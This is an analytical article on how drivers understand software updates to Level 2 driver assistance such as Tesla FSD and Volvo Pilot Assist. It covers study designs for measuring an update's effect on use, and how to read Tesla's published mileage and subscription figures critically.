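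A test like this doesn't measure how many drivers would make the same mistake, and van der Ploeg and colleagues accept that they probably missed some situations that could cause confusion. But the test needs only one car and a few people. It also revealed a fault in a diagram drawn from the manual, the document most assessors would have to start from.

### Do wrong answers lead to wrong actions?

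Evidence of a link between drivers' understanding and how they drive is thin and mixed. Mohammad and colleagues cite two studies that found one. In the first, drivers who were misinformed but confident made more lapses and errors in everyday driving. In the second, drivers with an accurate understanding kept safer following distances and responded faster, but only in certain situations.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025), an American research charity, summarises two experiments in which drivers answered questionnaires before and after training by video or in a car. In *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, Zhang and Kim report that the training improved drivers' knowledge, but they found no consistent evidence that it led to better decisions at the wheel. The link between understanding and better driving in the earlier studies may therefore exist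 partly because careful people both learn more about their cars and drive more carefully.

In the survey of 1,260 owners, Ford and Nissan owners described their systems in much the same way as Tesla and GM owners did, but said they would act differently. After a video in which a pickup's trailer swung in and out of the next lane, they were 29% more likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would steer towards the far side of their own lane, and 48% less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues adjusted for how people said they would steer without assistance and how often they drove hands-free. It seems possible to get used to how a car behaves without being able to describe it. But these are only stated intentions, and people who buy a Ford may differ from people who buy a Tesla in ways the survey did not record.

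If many drivers are wrong about something that could hurt them, that is a good reason to test the same situation on a track. Correct answers from most drivers are only mildly reassuring, since a driver can know the rule and still act out of habit. Neither result can be used to estimate the number of crashes. Half of the 838 respondents were wrong about what cruise control does after the driver turns the wheel, but that doesn't mean half of all swerves end in a dangerous surprise, because most drivers who swerve are looking at the road and can correct the car's speed within a second or two.

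Drivers' confidence is also worth measuring, because a driver who is unsure may glance at the display, while one who is certain but wrong probably won't.

### The same drivers before and after an update

Testing the same people before and after an update to their own car would give the most direct evidence. No published study appears to have done this, though several come close.

Jimin Kim's 2024 dissertation, *Driver’s mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, is the closest work to this topic. One of its studies looked at the effect of a first experience with a new system. Trying a collision-warning system made people more confident but did not improve their understanding, whereas trying a system that helps control the car improved their understanding without necessarily raising their confidence. Another study looked at what drivers carry over from a familiar system to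 a new one. Shared features were associated with a better understanding of the new system, and inconsistencies were associated with difficulty.

During the study by Reagan and colleagues, Volvo dealers updated the test cars' software twice at routine servicing, in June 2017 and July 2018. The researchers had not requested the updates, and the paperwork gave little detail of what had changed. The first update kept the steering assistance on in more places, and the second made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. Drivers who used the cars after the second update were distracted for about a third of their time with lane centring on, compared with 6% to 25% in the two earlier groups. But each group consisted of different people, and the last group also drove more than twice as many hours and received different training, which stressed the system's benefits. It is therefore impossible to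 tell how much of the difference came from the software. The study also measured drivers' behaviour rather than their understanding.

For *How Does the Tesla Model Y's Autosteer System Operate Post-Recall?*, Cars.com staff drove one Model Y over the same route before and after the recall update. They tested how the car behaved but did not examine what its owners believe.

A proper study would not be especially difficult. Suppose that when the driver turns the wheel, lane centring switches off but cruise control stays on, and a carmaker plans to make both switch off.

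The study first needs a comparison group, because people's answers drift even when nothing has changed. The carmaker could send the update to a randomly chosen half of the participating cars and to the other half eight weeks later. The choice should be random because owners who install updates early are probably keener and better informed than the rest. Without the carmaker's help, researchers could use owners whose cars do not get the update because of their country or hardware as the comparison group, but those owners may differ in other ways.

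To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% correct answers to 60%, the study needs about 360 drivers in each group. If a third will drop out, it needs to recruit about 540 per group. It should not recruit them from owner forums, and it should include the second driver in some households, who may never see a release note.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models of ADAS Technology* is a useful model for the timing. It tested 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, at the start and then after two, four, eight and 16 weeks and six months. An update study could keep that schedule and add two rounds, one two weeks before the update and one just after installation, ideally before the driver next uses the assistance. The round just after installation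 would show what drivers learned from the announcement, and the later rounds would show what they learned from driving. Drivers also learn from answering the same questions repeatedly, so some in each group should skip the early rounds. If they do worse later on, the others have been learning from the questionnaire.

The questions should be about the driver's own car and should not mention an update. After watching a short video of a swerve, the driver says whether the car will then hold its speed or slow down, or answers "not sure", and rates their confidence. Similar questions cover the brake and the accelerator, which the update does not change. If those answers shift as well, people are guessing. The last question should be whether the driver has noticed any change.

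What matters in the results is how each person's answer moves.

| Answer before | Answer after | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed (right) | Holds its speed (now wrong) | The driver has missed the change |
| Holds its speed (right) | Slows down (right) | The driver has learned the change |
| Slows down (wrong) | Slows down (now right) | The car has changed to fit the driver's mistake |
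| Slows down (wrong) | Holds its speed (wrong) | The driver is guessing or confused |

An average would hide these changes because drivers who become wrong as a result of the update can cancel out those who become right. The comparison group shows how many people switch answers for no reason, so the researchers can subtract those switches.

A smaller number of drivers, perhaps 40 from each group, would then go to a test track, steer around a soft obstacle with the assistance on and lift off the accelerator. The researchers would time their next use of a pedal and ask what they thought the car was doing. With the owners' consent, the cars' logs could provide the same timing for everyone in ordinary traffic and show how many times each driver has overridden the steering since the update. A driver who has not done so has had no chance to learn how the car now responds. Matching the logs to the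 answers would show whether drivers who get the question wrong are slower to correct the car.

Outside researchers also seldom know in advance which control a carmaker is about to change. They could get around this by asking a standing panel of owners the same short set of questions every few months. When an update changed something, the panel's most recent answers would serve as the "before" measurement.

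## Estimating how far a change shifts use

Removing one button press can change how often drivers use a function, even though it saves them only about a second. When the press is required, drivers have to make it every time, often at a busy moment such as pulling out of a parking space, and each time they may forget or decide not to bother.

A driver has to deal with a menu setting only once, but first has to know that it exists, find it and form an opinion about it. Drivers who never do this keep the default. Others keep it because they take it as the carmaker's advice.

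A change to the controls, such as requiring a second button press to turn on lane centring, mostly affects drivers who neither love the feature nor distrust it, because the others will use it or avoid it either way. The number of drivers in this middle group may differ greatly between city traffic and the motorway, so an estimate has to treat each type of road separately.

### A formula for the usage share

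For each type of road, the estimate needs four numbers:

- the road type's share of all miles driven (m)
- the share of those miles where the system is available (a)
- the chance that the driver engages it on a stretch where it is available (e)
- the fraction of that stretch for which it then stays on (s)

Multiplying the four values gives each road type's contribution, and adding the contributions gives the usage share: U = Σ (m × a × e × s). The numbers in this example are invented.

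| Road type | m | a | e | s | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 15.2% |
| City | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.2% |
| All roads | | | | | 18.4% |

Suppose an update removes one step, and the chance of engaging the system rises to 0.6 on motorways and 0.25 in the city. The contributions become 18.2% and 8.1%, so the usage share rises by 43%, to 26.3%, although the car drives as before. City driving accounts for 4.9 of the 7.9 extra percentage points, so an assessor who looked only at motorways would miss most of the effect.

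The example assumes that the extra sessions last as long as the old ones. They may well be shorter, because they come from drivers who previously didn't think the system was worth an extra press. If the added city sessions cover 0.3 of each stretch instead of 0.6, the usage share rises to 23.9%, a relative increase of 30%.

The usage share can also rise when nobody changes their habits. If holiday traffic raises the motorway's share of miles from 0.4 to 0.5, the usage share rises from the original 18.4% to 21.7%. An update released just before the holidays would seem to have increased use even if it had no effect.

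Different changes affect different parts of the formula. Removing a button press mainly raises the chance that a driver engages the system. A stricter attention warning, or a change in what happens when the driver turns the wheel, affects how long the system stays on.

An average may not show how much room use has to grow. An engagement chance of 0.5 could mean that every driver uses the system on half of all stretches, or that half of drivers always use it and the rest never do. An easier control may have a large effect in the first case and almost none in the second. Real drivers differ widely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and MIT lent cars to volunteers for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019), some never used the assistance, while one used adaptive cruise control for 41% of their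 miles on major roads other than freeways. An Uber driver quoted in TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) put his use at about 95%, so a simpler control could hardly raise it.

Outsiders seldom have all four numbers, but they can sometimes find the product of two or three of them. Teslascope's *Update Rollout* (2026) gives figures for one FSD version from June 2026, installed on 145 cars that the site tracks. Drivers used FSD on 68.8% of drives and kept it on for an average of 91.3% of the drive. The second figure must cover only drives with FSD, since an average over all drives could not exceed 68.8%. Multiplying the two gives about 63% of an average drive. This average weights short and long drives equally, and people who sign up for a tracking service are probably keener than most owners.

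### What owners do with defaults

Most field evidence on defaults in cars concerns safety warnings, which are on by default, whereas Level 2 systems have to be switched on. Adding a step to change either setting should therefore make people more likely to leave warnings on and Level 2 systems off.

IIHS researchers have repeatedly checked which systems were on in cars brought to dealerships for servicing. In the first study, from 2016, only about a third of the Hondas had lane departure systems switched on, but all except one had forward collision warning on, according to The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017). A follow-up covered nine carmakers and found lane systems on in 51% of 938 cars. In the latest round, described in IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), they were on in 87% of nearly 2,400 cars.

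Part of the reason may be that carmakers made the systems harder to switch off. Owners were more likely to leave a lane system on if they had to use a settings menu, rather than a button, to turn it off. Only one model in the earlier study used a menu, compared with a little over half of the cars in the latest one.

But carmakers changed other things too. More cars now vibrate the seat or steering wheel instead of beeping, and nearly all can steer the car back into its lane as well as warn the driver. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025) report in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* that the share of cars with lane systems turned on ranged from 56% to 99% across manufacturers. Each manufacturer chooses its own switch, alert and steering behaviour, so comparing brands can't show how much the menu contributed. IIHS calls the menu only a likely factor.

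In a larger American study, *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016) followed the owners of 1,958 General Motors cars for about a year, collecting data from the cars over the air. Lane departure warning was on when the cars left the factory. The two Cadillac models could warn the driver by vibrating the seat, which was the default, or by beeping, while the Chevrolet Equinox could only beep.

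Cadillac drivers kept the default vibrating seat on for about 90% of their driving time. The default may have had a strong effect, or drivers may have preferred the seat to beeps. The study can't separate habit from preference because no Cadillac came with beeps as the default. To test this, GM would have had to make beeps the default in a random half of the cars.

The default had much less influence on whether drivers used the warning itself. Equinox drivers had it switched off for 38% of trips at the start and 78% after about 10,850 miles. The figure rose from 20% to 38% in the Cadillac SRX and from 32% to 40% in the Cadillac XTS. People evidently do look for a switch when a function annoys them enough. The proportions levelled off only after roughly a year of driving, so a survey of these cars in their first month would have made the default seem much more influential than it was.

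Drivers may also keep a default after trying the alternatives. The forward collision warning came set to "Far", which gives the earliest warning. Drivers generally began with that setting, tried others between about 5,000 and 25,000 miles, and then went back to it. Inertia doesn't explain their choice, because they had already used the steering-wheel control to change the setting.

### Settings that return at every start

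A default has more influence if the car restores it at each start. Suppose a warning is annoying enough that, on each drive, one in ten drivers who have it on switches it off. If the car keeps that setting and nobody turns the warning back on, only about 12% of cars still have it on after 20 drives. If the car restores the warning at each start, drivers switch it off on only one drive in ten, though that proportion would probably rise as switching it off became a habit.

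Speed assistance warns drivers who exceed the limit and, in some cars, also slows the car. It would be a good test because the European Union requires it in all new cars. In the American cars that Cox and colleagues examined, which keep the driver's last setting, visual speed warnings were on in 71% of vehicles, and audible ones were on in 14% of the vehicles that had them. IIHS suggests that carmakers could make speed assistance switch back on each time the car starts.

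European evidence comes from surveys. The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025, and 46% of those with speed assistance said they switched it off at least sometimes. Most UK cars use software designed for EU rules, and Hyundai told Which? that drivers can deactivate such systems each time they start the car. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 59% of more than 500 truck drivers did not use their assistance systems continuously, and nearly one in five switched them off frequently.

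"Some of the time" could mean once a month or every morning, so neither survey gives the share of drives with the system on. No measured switch-off rate for European speed assistance was found. Drivers' stated tolerance for a reset is limited. In an IIHS survey reported by the trade publication Digital Dealer, nearly 60% of people asked about a warning-only version said they would accept it coming on at every trip, compared with 48% of those asked about a version that limits the car's speed.

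### Giving the change to some cars first

The surest way to measure a change's effect on use is to give the change to a random selection of cars and compare them with the rest. Software companies call this A/B testing. Weather, holidays, fuel prices and news about the carmaker affect both groups alike, so any lasting difference in use that is too large to be chance comes from the change.

Carmakers have fewer users to test on than websites do. In *Size matters?*, a collaboration between Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Liu and Mattos (2021) tested a method from medicine on a fleet of vehicles. The method forms two groups with similar characteristics before the experiment starts, which makes it easier to draw sound conclusions from a small number of cars.

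*An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software* (2021) describes further obstacles. Engineers cannot control where or when people drive, so they need large random groups. Some functions also perform differently with the seasons, so a test may have to run for a long time. The car also needs a safe fallback in case the experimental software fails.

The number of cars needed depends on how much drivers differ. If their usage shares have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a carmaker needs about 390 cars in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6 points. Measuring each car's change from its own earlier use reduces this to about 160, provided that a car's use in one period has a correlation of 0.8 with its use in the next. The sample size is the number of cars rather than the number of trips, because repeated trips by the same driver reflect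 the same person's habits.

Carmakers often release an update in stages anyway, and the cars still waiting can serve as the comparison group. These figures are again invented.

| Cars | Usage share before | Usage share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | 20% | 29% | 9 points |
| Still waiting | 20% | 23% | 3 points |
| Estimated effect | | | 6 points |

Use rose by 3 points among cars still waiting for the update, perhaps because of better weather. The updated cars would presumably have gained those 3 points anyway, so the update's estimated effect is 6 points rather than the full 9-point rise. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

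The calculation works even if the groups start at different levels. If the updated cars had gone from 25% to 34%, comparing only the final figures would give an effect of 11 points, but the calculation would still give 6. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, which an assessor can test using data from the preceding weeks. If use was already growing faster in the cars that were updated first, the estimate is too high.

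Comparing cars that have an update with cars that don't can mislead when a carmaker starts with enthusiasts, as Tesla does with its early testers, or when owners choose when to install, because the drivers who get the update first may differ from the rest. The fairest comparison is between all cars offered the update, whether or not their owners installed it, and cars not offered it. If the offer raises use by 6 points on average and 80% of owners install the update, the effect among those who install it is about 7.5 points (6 ÷ 0.8).

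### What else arrives with an update

A comparison group removes the influence of anything that affects both groups, but it can't separate the effects of two changes that reach the same cars together. The most obvious problem is an update that changes the driving software too. If it removes a button press and also makes the car smoother in traffic, even releasing it to cars at random would show only the combined effect on use.

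A free trial can make use appear to rise or fall, depending on the measure. Suppose 100 subscribers use a system for 40% of their miles, and the carmaker gives a free month to 100 other owners, who use it for 10% of theirs. If everyone drives the same distance, total miles with the system on rise by a quarter, but the usage share among cars with access falls from 40% to 25%. If a price rise leads the least interested subscribers to cancel, the average share among those who stay goes up even though none of them uses the system more.

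Attention warnings affect how long a session lasts. TechSpot reports that earlier versions of FSD required drivers to apply some force to the steering wheel periodically, whereas Tesla now uses a cabin camera to check that they are watching the road. A driver who no longer has to tug at the wheel has one less reason to switch the system off and is less likely to cancel it by tugging too hard.

Owners also try out new releases. One Tesla user interviewed by Nordhoff and De Winter tested each update on the same sections of road. If the car did something "really bad" a few times on one section, the driver stopped using the system there until the next update. Another saw little reason to use FSD every day between updates, because on the same roads "I'm not gonna get a different result." A new release number can lead such drivers to use the system more, even if the software is unchanged.

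Drivers may use the controls more after a release because they are curious, and a comparison with cars still waiting for it does not correct for this, because the owners of those cars have nothing new to try. One remedy is to give the comparison group a release with its own notes but without the change to the controls. An easier one is to keep measuring. If use jumps in the first week and falls back over the next month, curiosity caused much of the jump. If use settles above its earlier level, the change has probably had a lasting effect.

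How long to wait before measuring use depends on the change. Drivers may get used to one fewer button press within weeks, but the GM owners took about a year to settle on whether to keep lane warnings on. Some of the people interviewed stopped using FSD after a bad release until the next version, and one avoided it for about a month after the car braked hard for no reason. If the previous release was bad, use measured before the change will be too low, and the new version will seem to have increased use when it has only brought those drivers back.

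### The brake press in version 14

From version 14, starting FSD from Park no longer required a brake press by default. If use then rose, the removal of this step might seem to be the cause.

Removing it could add FSD miles in two ways. Some drivers who used to pull out by hand and switch FSD on down the road may now start it in the parking space, which might add half a mile of FSD use on a ten-mile trip. If one in five ten-mile trips changed this way, FSD's share of miles across all ten-mile trips would rise by one percentage point. Other drivers may use FSD on trips they would otherwise have driven entirely by hand, adding several FSD miles per trip. If that happened on three trips in a hundred, the share would rise by nearly three points. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that the effect on total FSD miles depends mostly on whether the change leads people to use FSD on additional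 trips.

Version 14 changed much else about the car. It was the first major FSD update in a year, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding*. The faults named in that title may have reduced use, while other new features may have increased it. TeslaMagz lists an option for where the car stops (car park, driveway, garage, kerb or street), which could keep FSD on for the last part of a trip. Version 14.1.3 added automatic cleaning of the front cameras, which could make the system available more often in dirty weather.

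Tesla released the new version in waves. In late October 2025, about half of the cars in North America with the newer computer had not yet received version 14.1.4, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla sends out large waves of FSD v14.1.4 (2025.32.8.16) in North America* (2025). But some of those cars already had an earlier version 14 release, in which the brake press was off by default, so an analyst would need to compare cars that moved from version 13 to version 14 with cars still on version 13. That comparison would measure the effect of the whole update, not just the brake-press default.

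To isolate the effect of the brake press, Tesla would have had to vary the press separately from the driving software. It could have done this because version 13 already had a setting to turn the press off. Tesla could have randomly divided cars into four groups, with results like these invented ones.

| Usage share | Brake press on by default | Brake press off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Version 13 driving | 20% | 21% |
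| Version 14 driving | 27% | 29% |

Here use rises by 9 points between the old car and the new one, but removing the brake press accounts for only 1 or 2 of those points. Removing it has a larger effect with the newer driving software, perhaps because people who like how the car drives start FSD more often and so would have to press the brake more often.

Tesla's existing records might provide a rougher estimate. Owners who had already turned off the brake press in version 13 got the new driving software but no change in how they started it. Owners who had never opened the menu got both changes. If use rose by 8 points in the first group and 10 in the second, the 2-point difference would be an estimate of the brake press's effect. The estimate would be shaky because people who search menus for a quicker start are probably keener on FSD and may react differently to better driving. It would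 still be more informative than a total for all cars.

Later events make a simple before-and-after comparison even less reliable. Version 14.2 began showing owners the percentage of their miles driven with FSD (Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla FSD v14.2 Introduces Self-Driving Stats and Smarter Pre-Drive Controls*), and some people may use the system more to raise that percentage. *Tesla FSD V14 Release Drives Record AI Adoption* (Blockchain.News, 2025), relaying a social media post, reports that about 1.5 million owners got 40 days of free access in late 2025. By early 2026, daily miles driven with FSD had risen nearly 30% in a few months, according to *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (Drive Tesla Canada, 2026). Nobody outside Tesla can tell how much of that increase, if any, came from the brake-press change.

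### A Volvo before and after two updates

We found no published before-and-after measurement of a control change on its own, for Tesla or any other carmaker. The closest is the IIHS and MIT trial, during which dealers updated the Volvo S90s twice.

The first results seemed to show a large effect. Drivers used Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, for 11% of their freeway miles before the first update and 20% afterwards. In *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation*, Reagan, Hu and colleagues (2019) associated the update with a doubling of those miles. Over the same period, use of adaptive cruise control alone fell from 11% to 8%, so some of the gain may have come from drivers who were already using assistance and now let the car steer too.

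The update improved the steering, but it may also have changed the controls. Volvo told the researchers years later that the updates had increased how much a driver could steer before lane centring became inactive. Drivers could therefore make larger corrections without losing the assistance, which should lengthen each session. Better steering would also lengthen sessions, and it would make the system available on more of the road.

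In the fuller results, which Reagan and colleagues published in 2024, the first update looks less important. The percentages below are calculated from the hours they reported for driving on freeways and similar roads.

| Drivers | Software | Pilot Assist on, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist on, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10) | Before both updates | 8% | 6% |
| Group B (10) | After the first update | 13% | 6% |
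| Group C (9) | After both updates | 44% | 24% |

Groups A and B did not differ significantly in how much they used the assistance overall. Reagan and colleagues conclude that the first update probably had little influence on use, because group B used the assistance so little. With about ten drivers in a group, one or two heavy users can determine whether an update appears to double use or barely affect it.

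The large increase is in group C, but the second update is not an obvious cause, because more insistent warnings to hold the wheel are unlikely to triple use. The researchers also recruited group C by different criteria, and its training stressed the system's benefits and included a demonstration by a researcher. The trial may therefore be better evidence of the effect of a good introduction than of the effect of a software change.

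In all three groups, drivers used Pilot Assist for a smaller share of their driving in the second two weeks than in the first. These drivers had borrowed an unfamiliar car, so their early curiosity was probably stronger than an owner's would be after a routine update. But a two-week trial would have measured group C's use at 44%, nearly twice the level of the following two weeks.

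## Reading a manufacturer's usage figures

Outsiders cannot hold an update back from half of a carmaker's fleet, so they have to work with the figures the carmaker publishes. The five common ones are total miles, miles per day, usage share, the number of subscribers, and miles between interventions (occasions when the driver takes over or corrects the car). All five can rise because the system has improved, but they can also rise for other reasons, including a change to the controls.

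Nearly all the figures below are Tesla's. We found no comparable current figures for General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise or any Chinese carmaker's system. GM and Ford allow hands-free driving only on certain roads, so their totals, even if available, would be hard to compare with a total that includes city streets.

### Seventeen billion miles

A cumulative total includes every mile ever driven with the system on, so it can never fall. If half of all FSD users stopped using the system tomorrow, the total would still rise every day.

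Reported yearly FSD mileage rose from 6 million miles in 2021 to 4.25 billion in 2025, about a 700-fold increase. In 2021 Tesla was still testing the software with a limited number of owners, so much of that growth comes from more owners getting access to it.

By 3 August 2026 the total had passed 13 billion miles, according to BASENOR's *Tesla FSD Hits 13 Billion Miles as User Base Reaches 1.5 Million* (2026), and Tesla said 5 billion of them were urban. Tesla's latest total is more than 27.5 billion kilometres, or about 17 billion miles, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026), a short notice on a Chinese car site. The Chinese wording, "assisted driving", could cover more than FSD, but the number fits the earlier FSD totals.

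Miles per day is more useful than a cumulative total because it can go down. According to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026), Tesla's cars covered about 14 million FSD miles a day at the start of 2026 and 29 million in late April. For later months, readers have to work out the rate from the dates on which the totals appeared.

| Date in 2026 | Total FSD miles | Average per day since the previous row |
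|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10 billion | |
| 17 July | 12 billion | 27 million |
| 3 August | 13 billion | 59 million |
| 5 November | 17.1 billion | 44 million |

The announcement of the 12 billion mark probably came some time after the fleet had reached it, since owners are unlikely to have doubled their driving for two and a half weeks in July and then cut back. The average from May to August was 33 million miles a day, which falls between the April and autumn figures. BASENOR used the 17-day gap to describe a pace of a billion miles every two to three weeks, but a rate calculated from two totals months apart is much more reliable.

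Daily miles depend on how many cars have the system, how far people drive at that time of year, and what the system costs. BASENOR lists several events in 2026 that added users: a version of FSD 14 for older cars, the launch in Europe, and the replacement of the $8,000 one-time purchase with a $99 monthly subscription.

The European launch can only have made a small difference. *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of Tesla's third-quarter results, gives the European total as 160 million kilometres, or about 100 million miles. That is around 2% of the FSD miles added worldwide between May and the end of September.

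Some totals can't be interpreted because the carmaker has not said what it counted. In December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included miles with a human supervisor on board. 刘 reported that two months earlier the robotaxis had driven just under 2 million miles without one. Either the unsupervised total had grown fivefold in those two months or Tesla counted something else in the new figure.

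### Two totals for 2025

The most detailed public record of where people use FSD is Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier the company prepared to win exemptions from European rules on Level 2 systems. It gives "nearly 2 billion" FSD miles for 2025, less than half the 4.25 billion reported elsewhere.

Most of the gap probably arises because the two totals cover different cars and countries. The dossier's tables, which add up to 1.91 billion miles, count only cars with Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4, and their customer miles for 2025 come only from North America. The larger figure appears to cover all cars in all countries.

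The dossier's year also seems to end in October. Tesla explains in the part on collisions that it froze the data that month for an audit with the Dutch vehicle authority. It does not mention the cut-off in the part on mileage, but the tables there are consistent with it. Miles driven by hand in cars with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, fall from 7.9 billion in the third quarter to 2.8 billion in the fourth, which is surely too large a drop to come from owners driving less.

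If the cars in the dossier kept up October's pace of about 280 million FSD miles a month, their total would reach roughly 2.5 billion by the end of December. The remaining 1.8 billion would have to come from older cars and other countries. That is plausible, since many older cars have FSD, but Tesla has not published the breakdown that would confirm it.

According to the dossier, FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times from 2024 to 2025. This figure, too, covers only cars with Hardware 4, and Tesla was selling more of those throughout the period. The increase therefore partly reflects the growing number of these cars, and it doesn't measure the growth of FSD as a whole.

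In the tables, FSD miles rose from 37 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 149 million in the second, when Tesla gave owners a free 30-day trial. They fell by 5% in the third quarter, although miles driven by hand rose. The trial probably explains some of the increase, but it can't explain all of it, because use would then have fallen much further after the trial ended.

### City driving before version 13

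Highways made up 68% of FSD miles in the dossier for 2024 and 63% for 2025. Tesla attributes the shift towards other roads to version 13, released at the end of 2024. Readers can use the quarterly tables to check this claim that better software changed how people use the car.

| Period | Highway share of FSD miles |
|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 73.2% |
| April–June 2024 | 69.3% |
| July–September 2024 | 67.6% |
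| October 2024 | 65.8% |
| January–March 2025 | 64.1% |
| April–June 2025 | 63.1% |
| July–September 2025 | 63.0% |
| October 2025 | 61.6% |

The two October rows are based on the assumption that the dossier's fourth quarters contain only that month. If so, the highway share had already fallen by more than seven points before version 13 came out, and it fell by only about four in the year afterwards. Version 13 therefore did not start the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Earlier software may have caused the initial fall, or the kind of owner who had FSD may have changed. The two yearly figures alone would give a reader no reason to doubt Tesla's explanation.

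The 5 billion "urban" miles in the announcement probably include all driving off the highway. They are 38% of the 13 billion total, and in the dossier, 37% of FSD miles in 2025 were off the highway. Only 26% were on roads that Tesla classes as urban collectors or local access. The other 11% were on arterial roads, where traffic flows much as it does on a highway.

### What share of the driving?

The usage share, FSD miles divided by total miles, corrects for the size of the fleet because more cars add to both figures. However, it depends heavily on which cars are counted in the total.

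In the dossier's 2025 figures for North America, FSD miles make up about 7% of FSD and manual miles combined. The share is 9.5% on highways and under 3% on local access roads. But the manual miles come from every Tesla, including those whose owners never paid for FSD, while the FSD miles leave out older cars. The share among people who have FSD must therefore be far higher.

Another part of the dossier indicates how much higher. To study lane changes, Tesla collected data over seven weeks in autumn 2025, only from Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. FSD made 61% of the recorded lane changes on highways and 35% of those on other roads. These figures come from the right group of cars, but they probably overstate FSD's share of miles driven. FSD may change lanes more often than a person would, and the study counted only lane changes made with the turn signal on, and some drivers don't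 signal.

Since version 14.2, owners have been able to see their own car's share on its screen. Drive Tesla Canada explains that the counter includes only driving done after the car received that version. It therefore can't show whether an owner used FSD more after version 14 dropped the brake press.

The counter also tracks use by car rather than by driver. Suppose two people share a car and each drive 500 miles in a month. One uses FSD for 90% of their miles and the other never uses it, so the screen shows 45%. If the second person is abroad the next month, that month's share doubles to 90%, although neither person has changed their habits.

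The counter is cumulative, so its percentage responds slowly to a change in use. An owner who used FSD for 40% of the first 5,000 miles and 70% of the next 1,000 will see 45%. Subtracting the FSD miles and total miles in an earlier reading from those in a later one gives the share for the period in between. Researchers studying an update could ask volunteers to photograph the screen just before the update, just after it and two months later.

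Screenshots that owners post online are much less useful, because people whose statistics show 98% FSD use are more likely to post them than people whose statistics show 12%. Owners have been able to share their statistics from the car since July 2026, which makes FSD "more social and interactive", according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

Sites that track Tesla software collect figures automatically, which avoids that problem but leaves others. The 145 cars in the Teslascope (2026) sample, for example, all had Hardware 4 and installed the same FSD version within six days in June, and 98% of them were in the United States. The average share of a drive spent in FSD comes from 249 drives, fewer than two per car, so the figures may mostly describe owners trying out a new release. Even in this group, 17% of drivers had not used FSD on that version.

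### Paying for it and using it

Tesla reports "active FSD subscriptions" in its quarterly results. According to a footnote in the second-quarter update, the number includes people who paid for FSD once as well as those who pay monthly, and excludes free trials. The table adds the third-quarter figure from 刘 and compares each number with all the cars Tesla has ever delivered.

| End of | Active subscriptions | Added in the quarter | Share of all cars ever delivered |
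|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1.04 million | 0.09 million | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1.10 million | 0.06 million | 12% |
| March 2026 | 1.28 million | 0.18 million | 14% |
| June 2026 | 1.48 million | 0.20 million | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1.74 million | 0.26 million | 17% |

The last column helps to interpret a figure from Tesla's October 2025 results call. According to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), paying customers made up 12% of "the current fleet". That matches the table's first row, so the "fleet" seems to include scrapped cars and cars in countries where Tesla does not offer FSD. The percentage must be higher among owners who could have bought FSD.

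Tesla's subscription count covers people who have paid for FSD, and its footnote doesn't limit the count to those who use it. Someone who bought FSD outright years ago and never switches it on would apparently still count. BASENOR treats the number as nearly equivalent to "monthly active users" and calls that the cleanest measure of engagement, but miles driven with FSD on would be a better measure.

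The way Tesla sells FSD can also affect the count. The count grew three times as fast in the first quarter of 2026 as in the quarter before. Tesla ended one-time purchases on 14 February, and some owners may have hurried to buy before then. New cars also add to the count. FSD came with over 55% of North American deliveries in the second quarter and over 75% in the third. A rise of nearly 20 points in three months seems fast for a change in drivers' opinions, and a change in offers or prices may explain part of it.

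Tesla reports the net gain but not the number of cancellations. A gain of 200,000 could mean that 200,000 people joined and nobody left, or that 500,000 joined and 300,000 left. The second case would suggest that many people try the system and dislike it. The number of cancellations would be more informative than any figure in the table.

Dividing daily miles by subscriptions gives a rough measure of how much each customer uses FSD. It was about 13 miles a day in January 2026, 23 in late April and 25 in the autumn. But Tesla does not count free-trial users as subscribers, while their miles are presumably included in the total, so a large trial would make paying customers appear to use FSD more than they do.

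The result can be checked against ordinary driving. In a note on how it calculates its safety figures, Tesla says its American fleet has over three million cars, which people drive manually for over 30 billion miles a year. That is about 27 miles a day per car. If the result is right, subscribers now cover nearly that distance with FSD alone, in addition to any miles they drive themselves. Perhaps people with long commutes are more likely to subscribe, or free trials inflate the figure.

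### The chief executive's ten million subscriptions

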